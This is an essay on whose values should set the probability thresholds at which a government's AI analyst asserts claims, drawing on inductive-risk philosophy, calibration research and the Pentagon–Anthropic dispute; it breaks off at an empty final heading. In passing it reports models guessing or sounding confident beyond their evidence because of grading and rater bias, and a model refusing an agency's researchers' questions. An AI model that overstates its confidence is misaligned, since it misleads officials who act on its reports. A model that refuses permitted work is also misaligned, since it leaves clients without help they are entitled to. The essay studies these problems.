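# Whose values should set the evidential thresholds of an AI analyst working for a government?

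## What is an evidential threshold, and why does setting one take a value judgment?

An AI analyst is an AI system that weighs evidence and tells a decision-maker what is true, or how likely it is to be true. Governments have started to use such systems for intelligence work. On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said in a speech that the agency had recently generated an intelligence report with AI for the first time (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026).

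Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that report the AI produced alone. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, uses the phrase "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) repeats the claim in its title without qualification. The most modest wording, "AI-assisted", is in *AI+Intelligence Summit*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the nonprofit that hosted the speech.

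Officials were clearer about what people would keep doing. Ellis said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and, as The Decoder reports, that humans would keep making the important decisions. In June the agency's director said that "only people can decide which path to follow" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). According to Ellis, AI would help draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, sort incoming material and flag trends for a human to look at.

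An AI analyst helps establish the facts that people use to decide what to do, but establishing facts also requires a decision. A draft key judgment must either include or omit the claim that a foreign port ships arms, even though the evidence is never complete. The evidential threshold is the level of probability at which the claim is included. Lowering it produces more false alarms (asserting claims that are false) and fewer misses (failing to assert claims that are true). Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid the other, which depends on how much harm each does, and to whom.

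Three parties could do that weighing. The developer, the company that trains the model, sets its default behavior and therefore sets some threshold, whether or not anyone there thinks about it. The principal, or client, is the government body that receives the reports. The affected public is everyone harmed by the analyst's errors, many of whom may live abroad and have no vote in the client's state.

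The first two already disagree about other things. Earlier in 2026 the developer Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the Pentagon. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that Ellis, without naming Anthropic, warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit what his agency does with AI. Those restrictions concern what a client may do with a model, but a threshold is harder to notice because it affects what the client believes.

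One possible view is that anyone can do the weighing as long as the client knows about it. Another is that the people affected must also have a say. Both views assume that there is a value judgment to disclose or share, but many people would deny this. They would say that an analyst should follow the evidence and leave values to the politicians.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers call this position the value-free ideal. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, says that in its usual form, only "epistemic" values, such as reliability, may influence how scientists draw conclusions from evidence, while social and ethical values may influence which projects they choose and which methods are acceptable. Because this is an ideal, a critic has to show that scientists would do worse work, or behave worse, if they lived up to it. Showing that real scientists fall short of it is not an objection.

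Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, tried to show that nobody could live up to it while still doing the job. His argument goes like this:

1. Part of a scientist's job, as a scientist, is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, or the probability high enough.
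4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of "serious".
5. So scientists make value judgments as scientists, in the middle of their work.

In Rudner's examples from factory inspection, an inspector should want much more evidence before accepting that a drug is free of a lethal dose of some toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Even with equally good evidence for both, the inspector could reasonably pass the buckles and hold back the drug. Rudner applied the same reasoning to significance levels in statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5 percent level accepts a certain risk of error. Rudner quotes the statistician Rosander, who admitted that the customary levels rest on practice and have no rigid theoretical justification.

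Rudner thought the usual arguments for values in science were weak. They rest on the facts that someone has to choose which problems to study and that scientists have biases. A defender of the value-free ideal can accept both and reply that values enter before the inference or in spite of it. Rudner's steps concern the inference itself. The best way to resist his argument is to attack step 1, as his critics did.

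Nearly fifty years later, Douglas widened the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She took the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel. It means the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A scientist can accept a truth, reject a falsehood, accept a falsehood or reject a truth, and Hempel held that a rule for accepting hypotheses has no clear meaning until somebody has put a value on each of these four outcomes. Douglas adds that, for any given test, a stricter standard of significance reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Only a better test, such as one with more animals, reduces both.

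Different institutions often make this trade in opposite directions. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* gives the examples of emergency rooms, which treat many people without heart attacks as possible cases so as to miss very few real ones, and courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Few people would say that either the doctors or the judges are reasoning badly.

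Douglas goes beyond Rudner by finding the same risk long before the final verdict. Her main case is a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats the pollutant dioxin and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reported different cancer rates. It was uncertain whether some patches of tissue were tumors, and each call risked an error with consequences. Counting too few tumors makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak regulation, while counting too many leads to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored re-reading of the slides helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Deciding what to count as a tumor therefore involved value judgments, which shaped the data before anyone used it to test a hypothesis about dioxin.

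Douglas allows values to settle how much evidence a claim needs, but never to count as evidence for it. A ministry that badly wants a port to be guilty should not raise the probability it assigns to the port's guilt, however much it would lose by missing a real shipment.

Her case rests on moral responsibility, and an AI system may have no moral responsibilities at all. In the reconstruction that Brown discusses, the main premise is that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everybody else. Like everybody else, they must therefore consider what happens if they are wrong, and when the foreseeable consequences are social or ethical, they need social or ethical values to weigh them. The argument doesn't require the AI system itself to have these responsibilities, because the people who train it, configure it and rely on its reports do, and they set the threshold or leave it in place.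 But it is no longer obvious which of these people has the duty to consider the consequences of error.

### A rule for when to assert

Elementary decision theory turns "it depends on how serious a mistake would be" into a number. Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Let C_FA be the loss from a false alarm and C_M the loss from a miss, each measured relative to getting the matter right, so that both correct outcomes have zero loss.

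| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst asserts it | 0 | C_FA |
| Analyst withholds it | C_M | 0 |

An analyst that asserts the claim is wrong with probability 1 − p, so asserting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Withholding is a mistake with probability p, and has an expected cost of p × C_M. Asserting is the cheaper option when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M

Adding p × C_FA to both sides gives C_FA < p × (C_FA + C_M), and dividing by the bracket gives the threshold:

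**p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)**

This rests on the Bayes criterion, under which a person should pick the option with the greatest expected value. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates it with someone wondering whether the ice on a lake will hold. Suppose he thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and skating would be as good as getting soaked would be bad. His probability that it will hold is 0.80, which is above the 0.50 threshold for equal stakes, so he should try the ice.

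Jeffrey also notes that in a choice between two actions, the criterion depends only on the ratios of the relevant differences in value, so differences of 1 and 4 give the same threshold as differences of 10 and 40. This helps because the harm of an unjust sanction has no natural unit. To set the threshold, someone only has to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss.

In an invented example, an AI analyst working for a foreign ministry examines shipping records, satellite images and an informant's statements, and estimates a 0.40 probability that a foreign port ships arms to a country under embargo. If the report includes the claim, the ministry will probably push for sanctions on the port. The ministry thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, because the arms would supply a war. People living around the port, who would lose their jobs to mistaken sanctions,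 think a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss. By default, the model treats the two errors as equally bad.

| Whose weighing | C_FA | C_M | Threshold | Expected cost of asserting at 0.40 | Expected cost of withholding at 0.40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Assert |
| Residents | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Withhold |
| Equal-cost default | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Withhold |

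Everyone here accepts the same evidence and the same probability. Data from a better satellite might change the 0.40, but it could not show that the ministry should have used 3 and 1.

The choice of values matters only when the claim's probability is between 0.20 and 0.75. Below that range all three weighings exclude the claim, and above it all three include it. But the range is wide, and hard intelligence questions tend to fall within it. The ministry's verdict also doesn't depend on the exact figure of 4. The ministry would want the claim asserted at 0.40 as long as it thought a miss was more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

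Weighting both errors equally by default is a value judgment, though it looks neutral, because it treats failing to report a real arms route as exactly as bad as accusing an innocent port. In this case the default favors the residents, but at a probability of 0.55 it would favor the ministry. A model can pick up such a default in training without anyone at the developer writing down how bad each error is.

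Combining the ministry's losses with the residents' requires someone to decide how much each side's losses count. Simply adding the two columns gives losses of 4 and 5 and a threshold of about 0.44, so the analyst would withhold the claim. But that sum assumes that one unit of harm to the ministry equals one unit of harm to the residents, and the ratios each side supplied don't show whether it does.

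### Could the analyst just report the probability?

One could object that the analyst doesn't need to assert or withhold anything, because it could just report a probability, such as 0.40.

Jeffrey rejects Rudner's first step, that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. His example is a scientist who has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and found no live virus. A physician who wants to inoculate children needs to be very sure that the whole batch is safe, while a veterinarian protecting a pet monkey can manage with less certainty. No single verdict serves both, and the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone whose stakes are lower. Instead, the scientist can give them both the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

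This approach has considerable merit. Different officials may read the same intelligence report, and one planning sanctions and another planning a few extra inspections are much like the physician and the veterinarian. Inspections that find nothing do little damage, so the second official could sensibly act on a probability of 0.40 even if the first should not. Given the number, each can weigh the risks of acting and of not acting. A bare assertion that the port ships arms would hide that the analyst thinks the port is more likely innocent than not.

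But Jeffrey's proposal lets the client set the last threshold, in place of the developer's default. Once the analyst writes "0.40", the ministry compares it with its own threshold of 0.20 and goes ahead, without considering the residents' threshold of 0.75. Giving the client this choice may be a good thing, but it is not neutral between the client and the people the client may harm.

Rudner had anticipated the objection. He wrote that to report that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, and accepting hypotheses takes value judgments. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not "accept" hypotheses about probabilities either. But he conceded that Rudner's argument was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities.

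Jeffrey seems to be right on the narrow point that a person can be 40 percent confident of something without first accepting a further proposition about their own confidence. But publishing the figure is an act with consequences, so somebody has to judge that the figure is good enough to publish. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, and repairs this part of it by distinguishing private decisions from public ones.

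Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* proposes a more flexible way for scientists to avoid value-laden decisions, which is to make their uncertainties explicit and word their findings carefully. His working example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The wording doesn't have to include a probability, which helps when the evidence is too poor to support one. For example, the analyst could write that the port ships arms if the informant is telling the truth about the crates he saw in March, a statement that both the ministry and the residents could accept.

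They could sign it because it commits the analyst to so little. The ministry wants to know whether the informant *is* telling the truth, and it probably has less to go on than the analyst does. Brown supports this point with the philosopher Kevin Elliott's principle against passing the buck, which says that experts can do harm by withholding a judgment that would have helped the person who has to act. Hedging makes a statement more certain but less informative. Brown allows that a heavy hedge is sometimes the best choice, but how much to hedge in a given case depends on how bad it would be for the reader to be misled and how bad it would be to be left uninformed, which are the same harms that a false alarm and a miss cause.

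Philosophers disagree about how much these replies must achieve to save the value-free ideal. Brown treats the ideal as all or nothing, so that a single legitimate value judgment inside the inference defeats it, and he reports a near consensus among specialists that it has failed. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, uses a milder version, on which scientists should avoid significant value judgments as far as possible. Probabilities and hedges serve the milder version well because they remove one large value judgment from the analyst's report. The port example helps show how many remain.

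### What the port report still has to settle

The probability that the port ships arms depends on what counts as shipping arms. Machine tools that could make rifle barrels might count, and so might a sealed container that changes ships there without anyone at the port opening it. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the 0.40 covers any military goods passing through, and that the probability of finished weapons leaving with the port authority's knowledge is 0.15. The ministry, whose threshold is 0.20, would go ahead on the broad definition, but even it would leave the claim out on the narrow one. The analyst should report both figures. But there are dozens of possible definitions, and, as with the liver slides, somebody has to make a choice, here of the two or three that fit on the page, knowing that an official in a hurry may read "military goods" as "missiles".

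The analyst also has to decide how much weight to give its sources. The informant has a grudge against the harbor master. The analyst would reach a probability of 0.55 if it took his statements at face value, and 0.25 if it left them out. A defender of Jeffrey could fairly say that this is purely a matter of evidence, and that the analyst should estimate how reliable the informant is and weight his statements accordingly. That is correct when a good estimate of his reliability exists.

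Analysts often have no precise estimate of uncertainty to report. Douglas gives the example of epidemiologists who rely on death certificates, which are known to be unreliable for certain rare cancers, at error rates that nobody knows well. The epidemiologists therefore cannot give a precise uncertainty for their results. An AI analyst that sorts thousands of documents has the same problem at every step. It cannot carefully estimate the reliability of each customs form, so it keeps some and drops others, and each drop is a small rejection with its own risk of error. Brown argues more generally that such upstream choices are too numerous and interdependent for anyone to hand them all to the decision-maker.

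The ministry's ignorance makes this worse. Douglas observes that the people doing the research are often the only ones who know where an error could occur. Before the first atomic test, for example, it took physicists at Los Alamos to ask whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A minister who reads "0.40" can compare it with a threshold of 0.20, but he cannot apply that threshold to a customs form that a filter discarded before the number was calculated.

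Last, somebody has to judge when a probability is firm enough to report. A figure of 0.40 looks the same on the page whether it rests on two blurry photographs or forty good ones. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends giving a range when the evidence is weak. He warns against "incredible certitude", or reporting exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. He also shows how a decision-maker can choose sensibly without first settling on one of the several theories that fit the data.

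Probability ranges are a more honest way to report uncertainty, and an AI analyst ought to use them, but they do not settle the port dispute. Suppose the range is 0.15 to 0.65, which includes the ministry's threshold, and each side picks the option whose worst expected loss within that range is lower. The ministry wants the claim included because its expected loss is at most 0.85 from asserting it and 2.60 from withholding it. The residents want it left out because their expected loss is at most 2.55 from asserting it and 0.65 from withholding it. Preparing for the worst case is also a policy choice, which a more relaxed official might reject, and Jeffrey complained that nobody had said when such caution is appropriate.

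The width of the range is also a choice. Manski points out that weaker assumptions give wider bounds and win broader agreement, while stronger ones give narrower bounds that people dispute. If the analyst assumes almost nothing, it can report that the probability lies between 0.05 and 0.90, which is safe but useless. If it assumes that the informant's past accuracy will hold, the range may shrink to 0.35 to 0.45, which excludes the ministry's threshold, the residents' threshold and the equal-cost default. The analyst has to decide how shaky an assumption it can rely on, and that depends on what would happen to the ministry and the people around the port if the assumption turned out to be false.

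## How do a developer's choices set thresholds, and may a developer decide them?

A developer shapes a language model's evidential threshold at several stages of training, usually while pursuing other goals, and no single setting inside the model controls it. Clients and users can then change the threshold with instructions and questions.

### From training text to the user's question

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, from which it learns which strings of words are likely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this produces some false statements even if the text contains none. Their proof considers using the model's probabilities to sort true statements from plausible errors. The model's error rate when it writes is, roughly, at least twice its error rate at this sorting. This sorting fails for facts that follow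 no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

These errors come from missing knowledge, and a threshold governs what the model does when it lacks knowledge. Pretraining helps here because it often leaves a model calibrated, which means that about 70 percent of the claims it gives a probability of 0.70 are true. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards some outputs over others. That later training can make a model less calibrated.

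Models guess partly because of how developers grade their answers. Most standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so a model tuned to score well will guess. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine grade this way.

They propose putting a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

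p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t shows that this is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only above the target. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3, and 0.9 means 9. (The paper prints 2 for the target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

A model forgoes 1 point when it withholds a right answer and loses t/(1 − t) points when it asserts a wrong one, so this penalty equals the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a miss, C_FA / C_M in the threshold formula. The port ministry's threshold of 0.20 corresponds to a penalty of 0.25 points, and the residents' threshold of 0.75 to a penalty of 3. Ordinary grading sets the penalty at zero, which treats false alarms as harmless.

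If a test of yes-or-no questions gives a point for a correct "yes" or "no" and nothing for "unclear", the best strategy is to say "yes" whenever yes is more likely and "no" otherwise. A model that has learned this treats a false "yes" and a false "no" as equally bad and never answers "unclear". Given a 0.40 probability that a port ships arms, it would write that the port does not.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, write that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harms, but that this is impractical because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary, or even random, targets in a test. That is reasonable for a test, because a model that does well at every stated target could serve clients with any threshold. But they also point out that without a stated target, no single model is best for everyone unless it is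 always right. A developer that ships a model without a stated threshold has therefore picked one compromise between false alarms and misses for all its clients.

Developers also train models on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model (a reward model) to predict which answer they will prefer, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this bias. The language model can then score higher by sounding sure than by being right. In effect, the raters lower the threshold, although they are judging prose and will not suffer if a government acts on a false alarm.

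Developers could use other rewards, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). The model states a confidence with its answer and is rewarded for being correct, minus a penalty based on the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if the model said 0.90, and 0.36 if it said 0.60. If the two parts simply add up, a model gains nothing by avoiding the penalty with answers it is certain are wrong and a confidence of zero, while an answer with an honestly stated probability p of being right scores p² on average. A model trained like this could report its probability and let somebody else choose the threshold, which is roughly what Jeffrey wanted scientists to do.

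Most reports express uncertainty in words, so training also has to connect those words with probabilities. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured the model's confidence in an answer by how rarely the others contradicted it. Then they added a matching hedge from a table and trained the model on the results. Their table gives "somewhat doubtful" for confidence above 0.30 and up to 0.40, "possible" up to 0.55 and "likely" up to 0.70. A model trained this way would call the port's guilt "somewhat doubtful" at 0.40 and "possible" at 0.41. The table is sensibly based on research into how people use such words, but someone still had to choose the cutoffs.

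After a model is trained, a client can give it standing instructions, which it receives before each user's question. A ministry could state its threshold there, but the model may not comply. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Eikema and colleagues measured how well the wording of three small open models' answers matched the models' confidence, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The models initially scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised this only to 0.55–0.59, while the better of two kinds of retraining raised it to 0.71–0.79. Newer and larger models may follow such instructions better, but a client shouldn't assume that stating a threshold is enough to make a model apply it.

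Developers publish some of their rules for handling uncertainty. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024, ranked a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a confident error is than silence, so it is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Both documents allow operators (the businesses or agencies that deploy a model) to adjust its behavior within limits that the developer sets. A ministry and the people around a port could both accept these rules and still disagree over thresholds of 0.20 and 0.75. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so it may not fully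 describe a version built for a government.

Finally, the wording of the user's question affects the threshold. A user who asks "Does the port ship arms?" is asking for a verdict, while one who asks "Is there any sign that the port ships arms?" is inviting the model to mention weak evidence. A user who adds "make your best guess" has set the target to zero, perhaps without meaning to.

### Nineteen models and eleven words

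An intelligence report that calls something "likely" relies on a threshold for using that word, and intelligence agencies have official scales for such terms. To test whether models use these terms consistently, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, including "likely", that ranged from "impossible" to "certain". Each model rated every expression ten times with no explanation and ten times with one. The researchers compared the ratings with human averages from a synthesis of 20 earlier studies.

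The models matched people fairly well on average. They ranked the words in the same order and agreed almost perfectly with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest gap was at "possible", which the models rated at about 51 and people at about 37. People have long disagreed about this word, with some reading it as close to zero and others as close to 50.

A gap like that can change a decision. If a model uses "possible" for a 51 percent probability, and an official who would act at 45 percent reads it as 37 percent, the official will do nothing, even though the model's estimate was above the official's threshold. More generally, the models gave both positive and negative expressions higher numbers than people did, so human readers will tend to underestimate the probability a model is reporting. Petridis and colleagues stress in their abstract that the bias is larger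 for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for this is thin, and in the body of the paper they call it suggestive. The extra bias averaged about 2 points, was borderline by the usual statistical tests, and was no longer significant when models explained their answers.

Individual models differed more than the averages suggest. In a second experiment, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and then separately asked what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was off by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6, and that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, by 15. Llama3-8B did worst, at 27.7. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four of the 19 models did worse. The researchers could not distinguish the results of one of these four, Mistral-7B, from chance.

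Smaller models were generally less consistent, so a client that switches to a smaller one to save money may change what the words in its reports mean. Asking for explanations made most models more consistent across attempts but increased the disagreement between models. This matters for intelligence work because reports usually give reasons.

The experiment is limited because it used a single wording for each kind of question, relied on old human averages, and tested the words in isolation. The researchers cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models give the same expression a higher number when it describes a statement the model treats as true. The gap between a model's "likely" and the reader's could therefore be larger in a real report than in this experiment.

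### Thresholds that nobody chose

The official who reads "likely" in a report did not make the choices that set the threshold for that word. Philosophers have used similar cases as counterexamples to the argument from inductive risk. A technician may follow a laboratory convention without thinking about it, read a figure off a sealed instrument, or rely on an algorithm that nobody can inspect. In each case, the technician makes a claim without weighing one error against another. These cases seem to refute the argument if it says that everyone who accepts a claim makes a personal value judgment.

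The reply is that an instrument's values can belong to institutions or to people in the past. For example, somebody decided how much smoke should set off a smoke alarm by weighing false alarms from burnt toast against missed house fires. A tenant who runs outside when the alarm sounds relies on that decision without ever having thought about the threshold or knowing who set it. So the argument from inductive risk still holds, but it raises questions of history and politics as well as personal ethics.

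Language models are a stranger case because even the developer may not have weighed the consequences of error. The people who wrote the tests wanted answers that were easy to mark, and the raters liked fluent prose. Their choices together produced a model that outputs "the port ships arms" in some circumstances and a hedged answer in others, though perhaps none of them ever considered this kind of question.

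The developer seems to bear some responsibility for its model's default threshold, because it can measure how the model trades false alarms against misses and can retrain it. If it does neither, it leaves in place a trade-off it could have changed. The developer therefore has a duty to find out what the default is, but that responsibility doesn't by itself give it the right to decide what the default should be, still less what threshold a particular client should use.

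Clients have some responsibility too, provided they can check what they are buying. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes two conditions for keeping control of a scientific tool. "Tracking" means that the tool's behavior matches the standards its users accept, and that they can establish this. "Tracing" means that they can follow how the tool reached its result. Both come in degrees. Tracing is difficult with a large language model, but an agency could test for tracking by giving the model questions with known answers at several stated targets and counting the errors at each. Kalai and colleagues propose much the same audit, and say that existing models may or may not pass it. Intelligence agencies would find this testing harder than most clients would, since they never learn the right answers to many of their questions.

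### The case for the developer

The best argument for letting developers decide is that someone should keep the threshold constant. Boulicault and Schroeder (2021), in *Public Trust in Science*, discuss the ideal that scientific conclusions should not depend on the particular features of individual scientists. Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that values in science do not damage trust as long as every scientist uses the same minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis. Torsten Wilholt later defended shared conventions on similar grounds. Without them, researchers would have to work out how each colleague had balanced the risks before relying on their results.

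A developer is well placed to supply that kind of uniformity. If one model serves a foreign ministry, a customs service and a health department with the same threshold, officials can compare its reports and learn from experience what "likely" means in them. If each office sets its own threshold, a claim could pass from one office to another without a record of the threshold it met. A customs officer would then treat a claim as established when the foreign ministry had accepted it at a threshold of 0.20.

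However, Wilholt thinks that conventions reflect a research community's implicit consensus, or at least its compromise, about how bad different mistakes typically are. A default that one company trained into one model reflects no such agreement, and the spread among the 19 models suggests that other companies do not all share it.

Fixed thresholds also protect an analyst against pressure. A minister who wants sanctions could tell the agency to lower the threshold for this one port, and the agency's staff may find it hard to refuse. If an outside company has built the threshold into the model, the minister can't get it lowered by pressing the staff. Uniform rules for scientists have a similar advantage, because they stop both tobacco companies and health campaigners from choosing whichever standard gives the answer they want. But a statute or an independent inspector might be just as good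 at keeping the threshold out of the reach of people who want a particular answer.

### John's high standard

If a developer did fix one threshold for everybody, Stephen John, a philosopher whose view Boulicault and Schroeder set out in detail, would want it to be high. His argument concerns scientists speaking in public. Their audiences want different amounts of evidence, and scientists can't tailor their claims to each listener because they don't know in advance who will be listening. Listeners can't check every study to find out which standard it used. A fixed standard solves that problem. If it is also high enough to satisfy nearly everyone, people can accept whatever scientists assert without knowing the scientists' values.

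This is attractive for an AI analyst because the developer would not have to take sides between the ministry and the people around the port. Both could accept any claim that the analyst asserted at, say, 0.95, which is above both of their thresholds.

But choosing a high standard still involves a judgment about how bad misses are. A threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a penalty of 19, so it treats one false alarm as being as bad as 19 misses. For a claim with a probability of 0.90, the ministry's weighing gives an expected loss of 3.6 for withholding it and 0.1 for asserting it. The residents' weighing gives 0.9 for withholding and 0.3 for asserting. The analyst would withhold the claim although both parties wanted it in the report. John's standard guarantees that nobody hears a claim that falls short of their own threshold, but it also suppresses many claims that meet everyone's threshold.

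John concedes, in a passage that Boulicault and Schroeder quote, that a high standard may leave scientists unable "to say very much at all", even when they alone know of evidence that others should act on. Boulicault and Schroeder give the example of a substance that is 70 percent likely to be a serious carcinogen, which is reason enough to avoid it. John suggests that scientists could pass on such results unofficially, though he admits that this would be practically and morally complicated. Schroeder has a rival proposal, based on the public's values, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

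The setting also weakens John's premises. A government's analyst usually knows its client, who can ask follow-up questions, so the analyst has less need for a standard that suits unknown listeners. The analyst doesn't know the people around the port, but if the report is secret, they aren't listeners and are affected only by what the government does after reading it.

John's approach also does not cover every value choice. Raising a probability threshold makes a model more cautious about asserting things, but Boulicault and Schroeder point out that many other value choices cannot be set higher or lower in this way. For example, telling the model to be strict does not settle whether machine tools count as arms.

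The two philosophers settle on a compromise. They would use high standards for research with little practical importance, such as the discovery of another moon of Jupiter, and the public's values where lives are at stake. Intelligence about arms shipments clearly falls into the second group, so even under their compromise the developer's high standard would rarely apply in the cases that matter most here.

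### Mandate and money

Nobody elected or appointed the developer to decide how many unjust sanctions are worth risking to catch one arms route. A government can say that it consented to the model's default when it bought the model, but that consent is weak if nobody told it what the default was. The people around the port haven't consented, can't vote the company out, and aren't its customers. Developers might gain part of a mandate by asking members of the public how models should behave, but they remain free to ignore the answers.

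The developer also lacks the knowledge to set the threshold well. As Kalai and colleagues say, the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the problem, the application and the users, and a company training a general-purpose model can foresee few of these. The ministry using the model knows whether its reports lead to sanctions or only to a letter.

Developers also have commercial interests. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Any company that sells AI analysts has some reason to make them sound decisive, because raters like confident answers and most tests give no marks for admitting ignorance. It also has a reason to give a large client the findings it wants. These pressures weaken the idea that the developer is a neutral party who can be trusted to stand up to the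 client, though they don't prove that any developer has set a threshold for profit, and a reputation for accuracy is also worth money.

Anthropic has stood up to a very large client over another matter, and what followed gives some indication of how governments regard a developer's authority.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", without Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute was about permitted uses, not about how much evidence Claude should need before asserting something.

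On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. In late August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she found it invalid under the statute and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

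The September ruling stands for now but may not last, because Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

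The appeals court's reasoning bears more directly on thresholds than the dispute itself did. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the law required no hostile intent on Anthropic's part.

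Training influences what a client reads, partly by setting the model's default threshold. An official who asks about a port and gets no claim back may not be able to tell whether the model refused on principle or had too little evidence to meet that threshold. A government that accepted the court's reasoning could treat a very cautious threshold as the same sort of risk as a refusal, though this is an extrapolation, since no judge has ruled on such a case.

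The attitude extends beyond the Pentagon: the CIA's Ellis complained about a single company's "whims". An agency that resents restrictions written openly into a contract would probably resent a hidden restriction on what it gets to believe, though it might welcome a cautious default if it had recently embarrassed itself with a false alarm. Ellis was talking about restrictions on use, so his remarks don't settle the matter.

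Some former national security officials disagree with him. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by 17 former senior officials, who argue that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes leads to a designation. Their argument also holds for thresholds if a developer's refusal to let a client tamper with them is a safeguard.

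Still, the episode shows how little a developer's decision can bind a government that dislikes it. MeriTalk also reports that by June, before either ruling, a Pentagon official said the department was about two-thirds of the way through its move away from Anthropic's technology. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. A developer that fixed a threshold against a client's wishes would run the same risk, and the client could buy a model with a different threshold.

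### What a developer may reasonably fix

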